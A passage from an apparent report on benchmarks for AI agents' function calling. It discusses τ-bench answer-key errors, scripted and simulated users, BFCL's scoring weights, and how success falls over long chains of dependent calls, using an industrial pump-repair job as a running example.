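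The same work found that, on the original airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, whereas each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. This result largely follows from how the tasks are scored. Reads leave the database unchanged, so an agent can make any number of unnecessary ones and still pass, as in BFCL.

The second version, τ²-bench, added a telephone company whose customers can also call functions. The agent cannot switch on a customer's mobile data, for example, and has to talk the customer through it. Similarly, an agent in a plant might be able to book a shutdown but need a technician to close the valve. For these tasks, Sierra stopped writing each one by hand and instead combined small actions whose effects software can verify, such as "toggle mobile data", into longer jobs, which makes it possible to vary their difficulty systematically.

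The newest version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 and has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026). Its new domain is a bank with 698 internal documents, which the agent has to search for the relevant policy and sometimes for functions mentioned nowhere else. To settle a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the rule, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the bank tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it still solved only about 40%, so searching was not the main obstacle. In a voice version, the simulated caller interrupts and the line is noisy.

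In *Hyper-τ-bench*, a related test, the model has to build the customer-service agent itself from a company's scattered records. Sierra reports that the best model working alone scored 23.9%, while a model of the same class working with an engineer who knew the business scored 82.2%. The models asked the simulated client at most four questions, even where 20 to 25 requirements were known only to the client.

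### Wrong answers in the answer key

For two years, many published τ-bench scores were based on faulty tasks. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and shop task by hand. They found reference solutions that broke the policy, one by issuing a forbidden compensation certificate and another by exchanging an item for the identical item. The instructions given to the simulated customer were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might be told to pay with "the credit card", though the checker accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these errors capped scores at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

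Their corrections changed more than the level of the scores:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last of the three 2025 models on the original airline tasks but first on the corrected ones. A buyer who chose by the original score would have passed over the model that did best on the corrected tasks.

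A Princeton University leaderboard also excludes faulty tasks. Its page *Benchmark* lists only 26 of the 50 airline tasks as kept, with the rest dropped because of wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy or ambiguous instructions. Princeton withdrew one set of results because, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, the worked examples given to one agent contained tasks from the test. τ²-bench inherited the errors in both domains, and τ³-bench corrected them. Sierra's software documentation, *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 repaired tasks.

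Recent scores are much higher. On 22 October 2026, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, listed Claude Fable 5 first on *τ²-Bench Airline*, with 80.2%. That is above the ceiling for the faulty tasks, so OpenRouter probably uses corrected ones. On the bank tasks, Artificial Analysis lists Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, about twice the best score at launch. The newest models may be missing from this list, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the bank tasks in its main index with a test of business workflows.

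Agents still fail half the bank tasks, compared with one in five airline tasks. The bank domain also most resembles industrial work, since a maintenance agent would have to look up its procedures in a large collection of manuals.

### Milestones, follow-ups and changes of mind

Checking only the final state of a conversation doesn't show where it went wrong. ToolSandbox, a test with 1,032 scenarios and 34 functions, also checks what happens along the way. It uses milestones, events that must happen during the conversation, and minefields, events that must not. For the pump, a milestone could be that the agent reads the production schedule before it books the shutdown, and a minefield could be any booking for another line. Such a booking would then count against the agent even if it later cancelled it and the final data were correct. The drawback is that someone has to write these conditions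 for every scenario.

ToolTurns adds vague opening requests and follow-ups that depend on the conversation. In one dialogue, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and asks when it is. The user means a Lakers basketball game in October, but the simulator reveals this only if the agent asks. After each answer, the simulator generates a related follow-up question. Gholami and colleagues found that all nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening requests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of the opening requests, 65.4% of the first follow-ups and 68.6% of the second ones.

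Some of this drop may come from scoring errors. The language model that judges each request is given only the function results from that request, so it can mark a fact as invented when the agent correctly carried it over from earlier in the conversation. Dialogue quality can also be a poor guide to whether an agent resolves requests. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall scores for dialogue quality but the second-lowest rate of resolved requests.

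*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the logs of real users of phone assistants, in which 76% of queries had fewer than ten tokens. In its dialogues, the user may answer only one of several questions, refer to a value with a pronoun, drop the request for another, or correct a value before or after the call has run. In the pump job, the planner might write "three days of readings" and then "no, make it a week". The benchmark marks the model's call at each point of the dialogue, which shows whether the model kept the old value. A model that handles one of these situations well may handle another poorly. Hammer2.1-7B, for example, recognised 94.7% of the changes of intent but handled only 55.7% of the changed values correctly.

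*CONFETTI* uses no simulated users; people wrote both sides of its 109 conversations. The checker cuts the conversations off at 506 points where the agent called a function, shows the model everything up to that point, and compares its next call with the original. No model scored above 41% when *CONFETTI* appeared in 2025. A mistake at one point cannot affect the next. For example, a model that miscopied the pump number in call 1 would find the right number in the history at call 2. The method therefore pinpoints errors well but cannot measure whether an agent finishes a job.

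### Scripted or simulated users

Three kinds of user have now appeared, and each distorts the score in its own way:

| User | If the agent asks a question | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Messages fixed in advance (BFCL) | the next message ignores it | punishes reasonable questions and detours |
| Language model (τ-bench, ToolTurns) | gets an answer | the simulator says something wrong, or says it differently each time |
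| Recorded history (*CONFETTI*) | the test moves on to the next recorded point | hides the consequences of earlier mistakes |

Scores can vary between runs even when a scripted user sends every model the same messages. When Kovalenko and Redchych compared runs of the same open model under conditions that made no difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations changed from pass to fail or back. This happened even though the models ran at almost zero temperature, which is supposed to suppress random variation. A difference of one or two points between two runs therefore means little.

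A language model playing the user adds its own variation, and scores differ depending on which model is used. Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Retail*, a collection of published scores, lists GPT-5.1 at 78.1 on the retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer and at 73.6 with GPT-5.1 as the customer. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think shows almost the same gap, 71.6 against 67.2. Two pairs of scores are not much evidence, but a gap of over four points is larger than many differences between competing models, so scores obtained with different simulators should not be ranked together.

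Simulated users also make mistakes. In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues had a language model check 1,272 simulated user messages for faults such as repeating an earlier message, ignoring the context or failing to advance the task. It flagged 42.7% of them. The same model then rewrote nearly all of the flagged messages, which reduced the number of defects found by a separate set of fixed rules from 335 to 197. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of original and rewritten messages, people preferred the rewritten one 63% of the time. Rewriting therefore helps, but many defects remain, and an agent can still fail a task because of the simulator's mistakes.

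A simulated user that follows fixed rules can still make such mistakes. In an early trial of the simulated user that answers the agent, Kovalenko and Redchych found that it said yes to polite closing offers such as "Let me know if you'd like to add more notes!", and Qwen3-8B then did work that nobody had requested. They changed the rules so that after the agent has acted, the user approves only a destructive action that the reference still requires. The user still checks which function the agent proposes but not the arguments, so it would approve deleting the wrong file.

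Simulated users are more realistic because they respond to what the agent says, and they are the only practical way to test thousands of conversations in which the agent has to find out what someone wants. But they simplify people. Cuadron and colleagues note that a real person asked for approval may answer vaguely, change their mind or approve without reading.

The pump job doesn't need most of this machinery. The planner gives one instruction, and the agent may only need to ask whether to go ahead with the shutdown. A script can answer that, as long as it checks the proposed line and time against the correct ones and rejects the proposal if either is wrong. Using a language model as the user is worth the added noise when the planners' real messages leave out information that the agent can get only through conversation.

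## Why most benchmarks favour conversations over long chains from one request

The pump planner sends one message and expects twelve calls. In the best-known conversation tests, the user sends several messages, and most of them need only a call or two. *DrafterBench* (Li, Dong and Shao, 2025) criticises recent benchmarks for focusing chiefly on "multi-step, multi-turn problem solving" and much less on long series of calls from one request, which the paper describes as more efficient for some industrial tasks.

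### What the claim covers

*DrafterBench* tests a common job in civil engineering. An engineer marks up a drawing with notes, software extracts the notes, and the agent makes the changes without talking to anyone. A person then inspects the drawing. Li, Dong and Shao interviewed more than ten construction companies in North America and concluded that this is one of the most labour-intensive simple tasks in need of automation.

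They object to interactive agents partly because these can be unstable and overly creative, whereas a firm needs the same correct drawing however the engineer words the note. Human involvement also reduces the time saved, and a firm may find it hard to build an environment that the agent can observe as it works.

The claim in *DrafterBench* is narrower than it first appears, because "one-turn" there means one model output as well as one user message. The model writes one program containing all the calls and receives no results before it finishes. The pump agent would struggle to work like this, since it has to interpret the vibration readings before it can choose a repair. The broader claim, that benchmarks neglect long chains from one user request, matters more for a plant.

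Other researchers complain of the opposite problem. *DICE-BENCH* (2025), a test of function calling in group chats, criticises most benchmarks for putting every value the model needs into a single user message. Wang and colleagues argue that single-turn benchmarks miss the variety of real users' requests. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) finds no earlier benchmark that combines more than 1,000 tools, tasks of ten or more steps and predictable results. Counting calls is a better guide than these complaints, because all of them, including the one in *DrafterBench*, come from papers that introduce a new benchmark and need to show a gap for it to fill.

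### Counting calls per request

Kovalenko and Redchych give the totals for the base version of BFCL's multi-turn test:

```
  734 turns ÷ 200 conversations = 3.7 turns per conversation
1,142 calls ÷ 200 conversations = 5.7 calls per conversation
1,142 calls ÷ 734 turns         = 1.6 calls per turn
```

Some turns could be much longer than the average, but not many. Only 3 turns need no call, so the other 731 share 1,142 calls, which is 411 more than one each. At least 320 turns therefore need exactly one call, and at most 37 could need twelve or more, as the pump job does.

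One objection to this count is that a later turn may depend on an earlier one. *LongFuncEval* (2025) includes conversations in which the user mentions an office location at the start and much later asks for the weather there. In others, the location comes from an earlier call. These dependencies test whether the model can retrieve an earlier value. But the user still supplies most of the plan by deciding what to do next at every turn, whereas the pump agent has to work out the plan itself.

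*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 753 calls in the 314 dialogues of API-Bank, an early benchmark. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, API-Bank's requests typically need one call. *CONFETTI* has 109 conversations, with 313 user messages and 506 points at which the agent made a call. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives the average number of calls per task for TOUCAN, TRAJECT-Bench and Toolathlon.

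Two newer benchmarks give the agent the whole task in one request. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has 224 tasks in business software such as Slack and Google Calendar. It draws each task's intended number of calls at random from 1 to 40, with short tasks more likely. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives the agent one compressed goal that may depend on earlier stages of a longer story.

| Benchmark | User messages per task | Calls per task | Calls per user message |
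|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | – | 2.4 | typically 1 |
| *CONFETTI* | 2.9 | at least 4.6 | at least 1.6 |
| BFCL, multi-turn base | 3.7 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| TOUCAN | – | 3.2 | – |
| TRAJECT-Bench | – | 6.4 | – |
| Toolathlon | – | 13.5 | – |
| *Agent-Diff* | 1 | 1 to 40 (intended) | 1 to 40 |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 20-stage tasks | 1 | 14 (median) | 14 |

A dash marks a missing figure. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because BFCL's count calls in reference solutions, while the 14 for *APIFlow-Bench* is the median among clean, successful runs. They also don't measure dependency depth. For example, an *Agent-Diff* task with twenty calls might create twenty unrelated calendar entries.

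Long conversations can also contain very short chains. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-management work, a simulated user reveals information over up to 30 turns. Only 235 of its 555 tasks list two or more expected actions, and only 164 require a particular order. In one typical chain, the agent takes a payment, sends the receipt, awards loyalty points and logs the transaction. The lists of expected actions may leave out calls that only read data, so the real chains are probably somewhat longer.

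The count supports Li, Dong and Shao's main point that the popular conversation tests require only one or two calls per message. It doesn't show that conversations outnumber single requests, and in BFCL single-turn items outnumber conversations by more than four to one. Requests that need ten or more dependent calls are scarce, whether they arrive alone or in the middle of a conversation.

Benchmarks with shorter single-turn chains already existed when *DrafterBench* appeared in July 2025. *NESTFUL* came out in 2024, and *ComplexFuncBench* followed in January 2025 with 1,000 multi-step samples. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, places such tests between the early single-call benchmarks and the conversational ones.

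### BFCL's versions and weights

BFCL shows how the emphasis changed. Its first three versions came out within one year:

| Version | Released | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | early 2024 | single-turn calls, with syntax-tree matching |
| V2 | August 2024 | functions and requests contributed by users |
| V3 | September 2024 | conversations on simulated services, with state-based checks |
| V4 | July 2025 | web search, memory and sensitivity to format |

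The V2 and V3 dates come from Gorilla, the project behind BFCL, and the V4 date comes from LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores.

V4 also changed the formula for the overall score. According to EvalScope, the "agentic" tasks (web search and memory) count for 40%, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and user-contributed calls, expert-written calls and "hallucination" (the irrelevance items) for 10% each. The last three categories are single-turn, and they make up 71% of the benchmark's items but only 30% of the score. On average, one conversation counts about four and a half times as much as one single-turn item.

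EvalScope's sample run of the model qwen-plus shows what this means for a developer. It used only ten items per category, so the scores illustrate the formula but do not measure the model fairly.

| Part | Weight | Score | Points earned | Points still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 40% | 35.8% | 14.3 | 25.7 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 37.5% | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| User-contributed calls | 10% | 85% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
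| Expert-written calls | 10% | 85% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Perfect single-turn answers would raise the overall score of 52.1 by 3.5 points, while perfect conversations would raise it by almost 19. The scoring formula has no separate part for long chains of business operations from one request, although a web-search question may need several searches in a row.

Some training work follows the leaderboard. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a training method for agents, concentrates on BFCL's multi-turn part. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on 100 of the 200 base conversations, keeps the other 100 for validation, and evaluates the model on BFCL's altered versions and on τ-bench. Since the altered versions reuse the same 200 conversations, some of the test material probably resembles the training data. That work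 dates from May 2025, before V4, so the new weights cannot have prompted it, and the leaderboard's popularity was apparently reason enough.

High scores gained in this way may not carry over to other tasks. *ToolHaystack* (2025), a test of tool use over long interactions, compared its results with BFCL's multi-turn scores. Models fine-tuned for tool use did well on BFCL but poorly on the longer interactions. Among general-purpose models, the two scores were correlated.

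Leaderboards do not seem to draw everyone towards conversation. According to *TRIP-Bench*, most work on reinforcement learning for multi-turn agents trains them on single-turn tasks with several steps. Leaderboard weights therefore explain part of what model developers do, but much less of why researchers design new benchmarks as conversations.

### Other reasons for the emphasis

The best-supported explanation is that single calls became easy. Even a fairly small specialised model did well on BFCL in June 2024, three months before V3 added conversations, so benchmark designers needed something harder. *PARL-MT* (2025), a method for training agents to track their progress, describes a general shift in research from single-turn to multi-turn function calling.

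Single calls were easy, which explains why researchers moved on from them but not why so many chose conversations, since longer chains would have been harder too. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the same shift as one from single calls to coordinating many tools over long trajectories.

**Customer service supplied early examples.** The company behind τ-bench sells customer-service agents, so its benchmark tests conversations with customers. Customer service has also influenced training data. To generate such data, *Close the Loop* (2025) instructs a language model to write multi-turn tasks that "mirror real customer service interactions". This influence explains BFCL and *HammerBench* less well, because BFCL's conversations deal with files, share trading and car controls, and *HammerBench* started from phone assistants. Consumer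 software in general may have mattered more than customer service alone.

**Short solutions take less work to write and verify.** The evidence for this is indirect. Mistakes in a reference solution add up over a chain as a model's own mistakes do, so longer solutions need more checking. Long tasks also have more valid solutions, so a fixed reference solution is less useful. *Choosing Before Acting* uses the language model GPT-4o on all three of its benchmarks to read each complete run and judge whether it succeeded. This saves work but introduces GPT-4o's own mistakes.

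A tester can also produce conversations without much working software. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) generates them for environments that keep no data between calls. A chain that reserves a part and then books a repair with it needs an environment that stores the reservation. Programs can now generate such environments, as they do for *APIFlow-Bench*, so the effort of building them should become less of an obstacle.

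**Industrial systems and data are private.** Benchmarks that resemble industrial work therefore usually depend on special access or on imitation. Li, Dong and Shao obtained more than 100 drawing files from design firms and construction companies, but still had to write synthetic instructions where they had too few real ones. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on workflow patterns from Zapier, a platform for connecting business applications. *SupChain-Bench* (2026) imitates a production supply-chain database and uses procedures that experts drew from their own experience.

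Public benchmarks without such access tend to be simpler. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) notes that τ-bench's synthetic database and functions are intentionally much simpler than real business software. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of industry agents, lists authenticity and industry specificity among the weaknesses of current evaluation. This is consistent with privacy being a barrier, but privacy explains the shortage of industrial tests better than it explains the preference for conversation, since real customer-service databases are private too.

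### Is industrial work really single-turn?

Some researchers reject the premise that industry needs long chains from one request. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe questions about running and maintaining equipment as inherently multi-turn in *Towards Multi-Turn Dialog Systems for Industrial Asset Operations and Maintenance*. They say an operator diagnosing a fault rarely asks just one question. The next question depends on the last answer and often refers back to it, with phrases such as "the same chiller" or "that anomaly".

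They built an agent for this kind of work, in which a supervisor model assigns tasks to specialist agents and stores the results for later questions. They compared it on 16 dialogues with an agent that writes a plan and then executes it. Task completion, as judged by a language model, was 0.850 for the supervisor-based agent and 0.617 for the other. Reusing stored results also made the second to fifth turns run about four times as fast as the first.

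These results are good evidence that an agent should keep its sensor data between questions. They don't show how often real operators ask follow-up questions, because the tests used only multi-turn dialogues. Similarly, the interviews behind *DrafterBench* identified a job worth automating, but not how many messages it takes. A plant can find out how common follow-up questions are in its own work by counting the messages in past maintenance requests.

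Short enterprise chains can also be difficult. *VAKRA* (2026) sets business tasks with only two to five stages, which combine function calls with document searches. Agents failed mostly at working out which person or item a name referred to and at matching information between sources, and had less trouble with the calls themselves. Asking the user "Which Miller do you mean?" would solve some of these problems more reliably than better planning.

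*SPIN* (2026), a planning method for industrial agents, gives a different reason not to value long chains of calls. When calls are slow and expensive, a good plan is valid and makes only the calls the task needs. An agent that diagnoses the pump in four calls is better than one that takes eight, so a plant should value long tests only if its jobs need that many calls.

The gap that Li, Dong and Shao described has begun to close. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) has agents build and study computer models of factories. Each agent receives the task text as its only message and works without human help for up to 30 minutes and 150 calls. In *SupChain-Bench*, the agent must follow a long procedure through the database to answer questions about orders. With *Agent-Diff* and *APIFlow-Bench*, that makes at least four such benchmarks in 2026. Buyers are no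 longer limited to conversational benchmarks, though few of the new tests resemble any particular plant.

### Which jobs fit which kind of test

A job needs a conversation mainly when the request leaves out information that only a person can supply, because the agent has to ask for it. If the missing information is in a database, the agent can look it up, and the job can run from one request. In 66% of the tasks in *Agent-Diff*, for example, the agent has to look up identifiers that the request leaves out.

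| Job | Where the missing information is | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Revising a drawing from written notes | in the notes and the firm's rules | one request, with all calls written in advance |
| Building a factory simulation | in the specification and in earlier results | one request, with calls chosen step by step |
| Booking the pump repair | in the plant's systems | one request, with calls chosen step by step and an approval if the plant requires it |
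| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault with an operator | partly in what the operator has seen and heard | conversation |
| Setting up a new customer's account | largely with the customer | conversation |

The number of messages is a poor guide to how capable the agent must be. Tang and colleagues sort industry agents into five levels. An agent at the lowest level executes a fixed series of steps and needs only short-term memory. The second level is interactive problem-solving, and an agent at the third completes complex tasks from beginning to end. Revising a drawing by a standard procedure and the pump job both start from one request. The revision may need only the first level, but the pump job probably belongs at the third, because the agent must choose a repair based on what it finds and adapt if the part is missing.

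In some jobs, nobody is available to answer an agent's question right away. *DrafterBench* includes notes such as "add the missing dimension" that don't give the value. The agent is supposed to log the problem, carry out any other instructions that are complete, and leave the rest for a person. Many of the models tested asked the user or filled the gap with a placeholder instead. Qwen2.5-72B's average score fell from 84.5 on complete instructions to 65.1 on incomplete ones, while OpenAI's o1 stayed at about 82 on both. These are old models, but the failure is still worth testing for, because an agent that asks a question overnight in a plant and waits for the answer may leave the whole repair unbooked.

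Other jobs combine conversation with long chains of calls. The planner might read the agent's report on the pump and ask, "Can we wait until Saturday?" The agent would then have to reconsider the fault, the deadline and the production schedule, and perhaps cancel a shutdown it has already booked. Neither a test of twelve calls from one request nor a conversation in which each message needs one or two calls would cover this.

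## Measuring long chains of dependent calls

Tests of long chains measure how quickly success falls as the number of calls grows, and some of them also show why.

### The compounding formula

Suppose that each call succeeds with probability p, that the calls are independent, and that any wrong call ruins the job. A chain of n calls then succeeds with probability p^n. The reliability needed per call is the nth root of the success rate wanted for the whole job:

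| Success wanted for the whole job | Needed per call, chain of 12 | Needed per call, chain of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 99.92% | 99.98% |

A plant that wants 90% of its pump repairs booked without a mistake can therefore tolerate about one wrong call in 114. For a 50-call job, the limit would be one in 475.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a chain can get before success falls below a chosen rate s:

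```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that gets 98% of its calls right has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 34 calls. At 99% accuracy, the chain can be about 69 calls long for the same chance of success, and at 99.9% about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the chain. Sinha and colleagues think that short tests make progress look slower than it is, because an improvement from 98% to 99% would hardly be noticeable on a single-call leaderboard.

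In practice, calls are not independent. The formula underestimates how often jobs succeed because it counts a job as failed even if the agent corrects itself after an error message.

Other errors, such as a pump number miscopied from call 1, spread to later calls. A tester who averages over every call in such a run may count eleven mistakes where the agent made one, so p^n again comes out too low. The formula can also give too high a figure, because calls in the middle of a long job may be harder than the isolated calls used to estimate p. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested models with unreliable tools and found that most were less accurate on tasks that needed more tools. Its explanation is that a single mishandled error is more likely to corrupt later reasoning in a longer chain.

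Jobs also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every call right in half of a plant's jobs and 90% of calls right in the other half. Its average accuracy per call is 95%, so the formula gives a completion rate of 54% for twelve-call jobs, but the actual rate would be 64%.

### FuncBenchGen: invented functions in a hidden order

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, introduced FuncBenchGen, a program that generates chains of calls and controls their length, dependency depth and distractors separately. It invents new functions for every test, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. It builds a task in four stages:

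1. It draws a graph of the required functions, with an arrow wherever one function needs the output of another.
2. It adds distractor functions. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function but contributes nothing to the answer. A disconnected distractor has no link to the required functions.
3. It gives each function a meaningless name and each variable a random three-digit value.
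4. It gives the model the function schemas, the starting values and the name of the variable to find, but not the graph.

Here is a simplified task with two required calls and one connected distractor:

```
Known: mfmjsy = 731          Find: the value of type_wdc

func_ayj   takes type_beo    returns type_wdc
func_pbb   takes type_beo    returns type_kol
func_yep   takes mfmjsy      returns type_beo
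```

The model has to call `func_yep` before `func_ayj`, which needs the value that `func_yep` returns. The distractor `func_pbb` takes the same value but returns nothing useful. In a plant, function names such as `check_stock` and `reserve_part` would suggest the right order, so FuncBenchGen is harder than most real work in this respect.

If any input is wrong, a function returns a random wrong number without an error message. If `func_yep` returns 482 and the model passes 428 to the next function, the model gets a plausible result and may build the rest of the chain on it. In industrial work, a miscopied pump number has the same effect.

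Jobs with the same number of calls can have very different shapes. With ten required calls, nine functions may all feed the tenth, so that the longest path has two calls, or all ten may form a single line. (Maekawa and colleagues count the links on the longest path instead of the calls, so their depths are one lower than those given here.)

The tests covered seven models with 5, 10 and 20 required calls, up to 40 distractors and many depths. The table shows two of the models and the reliability per call that would produce each success rate under the compounding formula. For example, a success rate of 0.725 over 5 calls corresponds to 0.725^(1/5) ≈ 0.938 per call.

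| Required calls | GPT-5, success | GPT-5, implied per call | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Pro, implied per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 93.8% | 46.5% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 90.8% | 14.4% | 82.4% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 91.0% | 6.0% | 86.9% |

GPT-5's success rate fell from 38.2% at 10 calls to 15.0% at 20. If reliability per call had stayed constant, doubling the number of calls would have squared the success rate, giving 14.6%, so compounding alone is enough to account for the fall. Between 5 and 10 calls, GPT-5 did somewhat worse than compounding predicts, reaching 38.2% instead of the predicted 52.6%.

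How the calls in a job depend on each other matters at least as much as how many there are. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the ten-call jobs whose longest path of dependent calls had two calls, but less than 30% of those whose longest path had between five and nine. The implied reliability per call is about 99% for the first kind and below 89% for the second. So a model has no single per-call reliability p that a plant could raise to the twelfth power to estimate its success on twelve calls. The pump job is closer to the second kind, because its longest path has nine calls.

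A linear chain of ten calls was slightly easier for GPT-5 than a graph with a few branches, perhaps because the chain offers fewer choices at each step.

Connected distractors lowered scores the most for nearly all the models. In one failed run, GPT-5 had already obtained the right value for a required function but passed that function a distractor's output instead. Disconnected distractors seemed to help GPT-5. At ten calls, it solved only 13 of the 45 jobs without distractors (28.9%), less than its overall 38.2%, but with so few jobs the difference may be due to chance.

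### Wrong values and a cheap remedy

Nearly all the errors in FuncBenchGen involved argument values. Of GPT-5's 6,054 faulty calls, 79.6% used a value the model had not yet obtained, and the other 20.4% used a wrong value for a variable it had already obtained. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent function or sent the wrong number of arguments. A check of function names and argument types would have passed these calls.

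As a simple remedy, Maekawa and colleagues added to each function result a list of every value the model had found so far, including wrong ones from mistaken calls. The list added no new information, but in jobs with five required calls and up to 40 connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Under the compounding formula, its error rate per call fell from about 9% to 4%.

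A plant could do the same with a small piece of software between the model and its functions. After each pump call, it would add a line to the result:

```
Known so far: pump P-204 | fault: bearing wear | part 004821 | line 3
```

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little from the remedy or got slightly worse, so a plant should compare runs with and without it.

### Newer models on long chains

GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models would probably score higher on FuncBenchGen. *APIFlow-Bench* tests 19 models, most of them newer than GPT-5, on chains of dependent calls.

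Its tasks begin with something broken. In one, a nightly data transfer has failed because a login token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, find the current version of the service, and report the live reading with its reference number. An outdated version still responds, but returns different numbers. The agent passes only if it gets the reading from the current version and reports it correctly, so a plausible number from the wrong call fails, as in FuncBenchGen.

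Each stage of a chain is also a separate task, so the compounding formula can be tested directly. The models passed 92.9% of the single-stage tasks and 74.4% of the 20-stage chains, excluding two groups of chains that include versions no model ever passed. If the stages had failed independently, the models would have passed only 41.4% of the chains, with the same groups excluded. With those groups included, the models passed 60.9% of the chains.

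The scoring partly explains this surprisingly good result. The checker examines the last stage and the earlier stages that the final result depends on, but not every intermediate step. Successful runs needed a median of only 14 calls for 20 stages, so the agents could skip some of the work. The paper's other explanation is that models that can handle the early stages of a simulated service can usually handle the later ones too.

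In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the agent left the data in the correct state but then reported the result wrongly or incompletely. A pump agent that made this mistake would book the whole repair and then give the planner the wrong work order number. Almost all of these failures came from two of the simulated services, so the problem probably lies in particular tasks more than in long chains generally.

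The models differed much more in how consistently they solved tasks than in how many they could solve at least once. Each model attempted every task five times. The share of tasks solved at least once ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Repeated attempts are fine for looking up a vibration limit, but an agent must book a plant shutdown correctly the first time.

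*CodeWalk* (2026) found the opposite of the APIFlow result in a different kind of work, writing computer-checked proofs for programs made of several connected functions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94.0% of the tasks with one function but only 35.0% of those with three, where the compounding formula predicts 83%. Connecting the functions added work because the proof for each one also had to justify how the rest of the program used it.

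These tasks involve no function calls, but the pump job has a similar complication. The time in the work order has to fit the technician's availability, the production schedule and the repair deadline. A model could retrieve all three correctly and still choose a time that conflicts with one of them. Multiplying the success rates of separate calls doesn't account for this kind of error, so a plant has to test the whole job.

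### Long execution when the plan is given

FuncBenchGen tests planning and execution together. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving the model both the plan and all the knowledge it needed.

The test uses a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common English words. Each user message names one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The test contains no function calls, but keeping the total current resembles carrying a part number or a booking time through a long job.

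Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 messages in more than half its runs. It was not using reasoning, the text that many current models write for themselves before they answer. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping track of the total.

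**Past errors made new ones more likely.** The models' accuracy fell as the conversation went on, even when an addition counted as correct if it followed from the model's own previous total, right or wrong. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got the hundredth addition wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost always got that addition right when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

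**Reasoning removed this effect.** With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at the hundredth message when all their earlier answers had been wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in response to one message. Even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

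FuncBenchGen shows a similar benefit from reasoning for real function calls. When Maekawa and colleagues reduced GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum, it solved fewer than 20% of the five-call jobs that contained distractors. A plant that turns reasoning down to save money should therefore repeat its tests on long jobs, even if single calls still look fine.

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found the same decline in a second artificial task. Models received a table of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk" and then a series of actions to follow. Smaller models became less accurate after their own mistakes. When one message contained two actions instead of one, performance collapsed without reasoning and was much better with it.

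The layout of the rules mattered too, even when their number stayed at 80. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 50 actions perfectly when the table had 40 states with two possible actions each, but it was right only about half the time at the end when the table had two states with 40 possible actions each. This suggests that a written procedure with many simple decisions may be easier for an agent than one with a few decisions that each have dozens of branches.

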